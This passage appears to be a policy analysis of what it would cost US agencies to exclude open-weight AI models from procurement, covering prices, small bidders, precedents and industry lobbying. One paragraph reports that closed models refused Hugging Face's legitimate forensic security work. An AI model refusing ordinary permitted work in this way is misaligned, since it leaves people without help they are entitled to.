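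Large companies seem more cautious about open-weight models than the token counts suggest. A few heavy users can account for most of the tokens. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that these models were far from the norm in large firms, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Government agencies share some of those industries' reasons for keeping data on their own machines, so they may use open-weight models more than the average large organisation does, at least where no ban applies.

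### Commercial products and investors

A firm that sells similar software to government agencies and businesses may remove an excluded model from both versions. Switching models can be easy, and on Vercel's gateway it takes one line of code, but a firm that keeps two models has to test both, fix faults in both and keep the excluded one out of the government version. A large contractor can afford this, while a small one will often choose a single model that it can use for all its customers.

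The wording of a ban also affects how much of a contractor's business it covers. The defence ban on Chinese AI leaves contractors free to use it in their commercial work. Defense Secretary Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic, which Judge Lin found unlawful, would have covered their commercial dealings too.

Customers may not come back after a short ban. When Claude Fable 5 became available again on 1 July after three weeks under export controls, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Anthropic could replace the customers it lost because it had one of the strongest models available. A small developer with several close rivals might not have been able to.

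Investors would probably worry more about lost commercial customers than about lost federal sales. Brookings points out that open-weight companies already attract far less venture capital than OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight companies earn money by hosting models, adapting them for customers and building agents. A start-up that hopes to sell these services to federal agencies would have a weaker case for funding if its model were ineligible.

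There is no good evidence on how large this effect would be. Anthropic kept more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month measured, including those after President Trump's order against it, so a conflict with the government does not always drive away private customers. But Anthropic had a leading model and challenged the order in court. An open-weight start-up with neither advantage could find it much harder to keep its customers.

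### Bidders and prices

Open weights let a small integrator offer an AI product without a laboratory's permission. This market still has many small firms. Denford and colleagues found that 87% of firms had only one or two contracts and that agencies reserved about 34% of contracts for small businesses, although large vendors held most of the contract value.

Most of these firms could rebuild their products on a closed model, so excluding open-weight models would not automatically remove them. But they would then depend on a supplier that may also sell directly to the agency, often at a price no integrator can match. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for $1 per agency for a year. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. GSA also arranged for agencies to use Meta's Llama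 models, which they did not have to buy because the weights were free.

The laboratories presumably accept such prices because they hope to charge more later. An open-weight alternative limits how much they can raise them. Suppose an agency could run an equally good open model for $300,000 a year and would spend $100,000 on switching. The closed supplier can't charge much more than $400,000 in the first year without giving the agency a reason to leave. If the agency may not use open models, the limit depends instead on the price of the next-best closed model. Competition between OpenAI, Google, xAI and others might keep that price low, so exclusion would raise prices most for tasks that only one closed supplier does well.

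The average price gap between open and closed models is large. Using the August shares of spending and tokens, the price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one is:

(14 / 56) / (86 / 44) ≈ 0.13

Open-weight tokens therefore cost about an eighth as much. But customers tend to send easier work to cheaper models, so this ratio exaggerates the saving for an agency that needs a strong model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. In September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. In another of the report's comparisons, an open model was two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

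Cheap closed models also limit what an agency would lose without open-weight models. According to Vercel, a GPT-5-Nano token costs a sixth of the average on its gateway, and a DeepSeek V4 Flash token costs a sixteenth. An agency that uses AI to sort incoming mail could move from DeepSeek to GPT-5-Nano and still pay very little. Buyers also change models to save money. Vercel attributes all of July's fall in its average price to changes in which models customers chose, and the average fell another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

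Public buyers change models much more slowly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks. If use kept halving at that rate, a model would have only about 5% of its original traffic left after a six-month approval process:

2^(−26/6) ≈ 0.05

An older model can still do a stable task well, so an agency wouldn't need every new release. But if approving each version took six months, agencies would pay more than other buyers for the same capability. Closed models would face the same delay, and an agency could shorten it by approving the hosting arrangement once and retesting only the new model.

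### Dependence on one supplier

An agency that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has a dispute with the government. This matters particularly outside the United States. During the Fable suspension, any European agency that used the model lost access because of a decision in Washington. An agency running an open-weight model on a local server could have kept working.

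Open weights do not remove dependence altogether. The agency still needs chips, people who can maintain the system, and eventually a better model. If only one integrator understands how the assistant connects to the agency's records, it can be as hard to replace as a laboratory. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring the integrator to hand over its code, test questions and fine-tuned weights at the end of the contract.

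A ban on Chinese models would still leave agencies with American and European open models. This would reduce the damage, though agencies would have fewer strong open models to choose from. Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights by September, so the choice may be improving.

### Isolated systems

Some agencies need to run AI on systems with no outside connection, such as classified networks. Open weights suit this well because an agency can copy the model's files onto those systems and run it there. Brookings adds that local models avoid network delays and keep working during an outage, which matters for uses such as search and rescue drones.

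Closed suppliers can serve isolated systems too. Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on disconnected servers, and Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. But an agency needs the supplier's agreement, and the supplier decides which sites and hardware to support. Losing open weights would therefore do the most harm at small or unusual installations that a large AI lab has no commercial reason to serve.

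Exclusion could also deprive security teams of a useful tool. In July, Hugging Face turned to an open model after closed ones refused its forensic work. According to Brookings, it used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. A Pentagon team in the same position would probably need a waiver, because compression doesn't change the model's Chinese origin. The Pentagon could prepare by approving an American open model for such work or by negotiating access to closed models that don't refuse it.

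### A low and a high estimate

Suppose the US government stopped buying every product that contains an open-weight model, American or foreign. No current rule does this, but the case shows how large the costs could be. The first cost is the higher price of closed models:

extra cost = S × m × w × (1/p − 1)

S is yearly federal AI spending, m is the share of S that pays for running models, w is the share of that running cost that goes to open-weight models, and p is the price of an open-weight model as a fraction of the price of a similar closed one. Excluding open-weight models would also require agencies to replace them in existing products, and weaker competition could raise the price of affected contracts.

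| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI spending (S) | $1.9 billion | $2.9 billion | GovWin; Denford and colleagues |
| Share spent on running models (m) | 5% | 20% | Assumption |
| Open-weight share of that spending (w) | 5% | 14% | Assumption; Vercel data for August |
| Open price compared with closed (p) | 60% | 30% | Mozilla |
| Contracts that use an open-weight model | 5% | 20% | Assumption |
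| Cost of replacing the model in each | $20,000 | $250,000 | Assumption |
| Price rise on those contracts from weaker competition | 1% | 5% | Assumption |

Little of the money is spent on running models because most of it goes on people and software. Firms in professional services and information account for 98% of the spending that Denford and colleagues could classify by industry.

| First-year cost | Low case | High case |
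|---|---|---|
| Higher model prices | $3 million | $189 million |
| Replacing models | $2 million | $87 million |
| Weaker competition | $1 million | $29 million |
| Total | About $6 million | About $305 million |
| Share of AI spending | 0.3% | 11% |

In the low case, few people outside the affected firms would notice the effects. In the high case, agencies would lose about a tenth of their AI budget in the first year and somewhat less once they had replaced their models. Higher model prices account for over half the total cost in both cases, so the most useful missing figure is what agencies spend running open-weight models.

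The high case is probably too high for now, because most of the market is in defence, where Chinese models are already unavailable. While the $1 deals last, moving some users to a closed chatbot could save money. But the estimate could become too low if agencies start running many agents, because tokens would then account for much more of each contract's cost. Agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

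The estimate also leaves out the benefits of exclusion. If each incident involving a compromised model caused $100 million of damage, a ban would pay for itself in the low case by reducing the yearly chance of an incident by six percentage points. In the high case, it would have to prevent about three incidents a year. Banning only a few suspect models could provide much of the same security benefit at a fraction of the cost.

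### What earlier procurement rules did to small suppliers

The ban on Huawei equipment is the closest precedent for an exclusion by origin. Congress passed it in 2018, and it took effect in two stages. From August 2019, agencies could not buy equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies. From August 2020, they also could not contract with firms that used such equipment as an important part of any system, even if the firms used it only for commercial work. Regulators expected the second stage to cost contractors more than $10 billion in its first year, much of it for finding out what equipment they had.

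Small firms struggled most to replace equipment. A separate programme required rural telephone companies that took federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs were about $5 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could initially cover only about 40% of each claim. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it created the programme.

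Replacing a model is far cheaper than replacing a network, so the $5 billion is no guide to the cost of an AI ban. The search for affected products is a better comparison, because a contractor may not know which model runs inside a tool it bought, just as many firms didn't know who had made the parts in their security cameras. If Congress extended the AI ban to contractors' commercial work, as it did with Huawei, this search could easily cost more than replacing the models. We can also learn little about safety enforcement from the Huawei ban, because Huawei couldn't become eligible by improving its equipment.

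Cloud security authorisation shows what happens when a supplier can qualify but has to pay a large fixed cost. In a 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, cloud companies put the cost of FedRAMP authorisation at about $300,000 to $3.7 million. For a firm with a single $400,000 order, even the lower figure would take most of the revenue. Palantir now charges smaller software companies to run their products inside its own authorised environment. This brings more small suppliers into the market, but also makes them depend on a larger competitor.

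The same could happen with rules on models. If each integrator had to test its model for dangerous capabilities, small firms might rent a pre-tested model from a large cloud company. That would be tolerable if the cloud company offered several open models and let firms take their fine-tuned weights with them if they left. FedRAMP is an imperfect comparison, though, because each cloud service has its own security arrangements, while thousands of firms can use the same weights. One good test of the original model could serve all those firms, provided each firm retested its own changes.

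In November 2025, the Pentagon began phasing in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for contractors that handle sensitive defence information. It estimated that a small firm needing an outside assessment would pay about $105,000 over three years. That estimate excludes the cost of the security measures because earlier rules already required them, so a firm that hadn't complied with those rules would pay much more.

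The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts had fallen by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, although spending with them had risen. People sometimes blame cybersecurity requirements for this decline, but it came before the certification programme and had other causes, including a policy of buying more through large shared contracts. The figures show that the number of suppliers can fall while spending rises, but they don't measure the effect of cybersecurity rules. To measure the effect of an AI exclusion, agencies should track both the number of bidders and the money small firms receive.

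### The case for neutral procurement

The broadest defence of open models came in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and officials discussed restricting Chinese models. More than 230 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and Microsoft counted over 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories say that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one provider. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training resources and no premature restrictions. They don't propose a specific procurement rule.

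Most signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) explains that cloud companies compete to host open models, chipmakers supply the hardware and software companies build products on top. Nvidia, Amazon and Palantir fit this pattern. Google and OpenAI have more mixed interests, since they release some open-weight models but earn most of their model revenue from closed ones. Both signed after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Their signatures are therefore slightly better evidence than Nvidia's, though they may have signed partly to avoid criticism.

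The Business Software Alliance (BSA) made the most specific proposal on procurement. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) asks agencies to judge systems on performance, security and fitness for purpose, and to hold organisations responsible for how they deploy a model rather than for how its developer released it. It also calls for government guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. On 2 December, the group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and argued that many industries benefit from the lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

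In a July letter to the Senate, BSA describes itself as the trade association of the enterprise software industry (BSA, 2026). Its members buy models to build into their products, so they benefit when several suppliers compete. Public agencies share that interest because they are also customers. But BSA's members would also benefit from a rule that made developers or agencies responsible for faults instead of the firms that sell the software, and the agencies' interests differ there.

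Agencies can consider how a developer released a model and still procure neutrally. Published weights make a model easier to test but impossible to recall, and both affect security. An agency could treat bids equally by asking every integrator how it would respond to a newly discovered flaw. An integrator selling a closed model might rely on the developer to fix the flaw, while one using open weights might promise to replace the model within a week.

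Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models for a different reason, comparing it with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, reduced innovation at home and left foreign markets to Chinese manufacturers. The analogy suits a general ban better than a procurement rule, because agencies are a small part of the market and private customers could keep using the models. A procurement ban might help American open-weight start-ups by giving them customers that Chinese laboratories can't serve. Brookings also has a possible conflict of interest. It discloses general donations from Amazon, which hosts both open and closed models, but says donations do not influence its findings.

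### Anthropic's position and the charge of protectionism

Anthropic did not sign the letter. White House adviser David Sacks and others accused it of using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

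He argues mainly that a ban wouldn't stop the people he worries about, because terrorists and hostile governments can download the weights whether or not American businesses may use them. He prefers tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. His reasoning also counts against using procurement to prevent misuse, since attackers don't bid for public contracts, but it doesn't apply when an agency keeps a suspect model out of its own systems to protect itself.

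Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the question. In July it received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other providers combined. It has no model among the cheapest on the market, so customers who want to cut costs sharply have to switch providers. Stronger open models threaten its higher prices. Controls on chips and distillation would also slow the Chinese laboratories that compete with it at the lowest prices.

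A policy isn't wrong just because its supporters would benefit, so it is more useful to look at how mandatory testing would affect competitors. Testing has a fixed cost, and in the earlier example the compliance bill took up ten times as large a share of the budget for a $100 million developer as for a $2 billion one. Exempting less capable models would protect most small developers, but a start-up that trained a strong model cheaply would be protected only if the government paid for the tests.

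The same test can also have different results for open and closed models. As under the EU Code, a closed developer might pass with a dangerous model by controlling who uses it, while an open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Above a certain level of capability, applying the same rule to both could leave only closed models on the market. This supports Sacks's charge more than any evidence about Anthropic's motives does. But if the danger is real, a good test should produce this difference.

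Amodei wants testing to determine whether open weights increase the danger. He is most doubtful that wide access helps defenders in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, it could withhold that part, publish the remaining weights and still pass the same test.

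Who runs the tests would matter a great deal, because rivals would have good reason to suspect the results if the large closed laboratories helped set the pass mark and then sold agencies the models that passed. A public body could reduce that suspicion by publishing the standard, paying independent testers and applying the same limits to its own purchases of closed models. Competitors could then challenge a particular test result, which is much easier than proving why Anthropic wanted the test.
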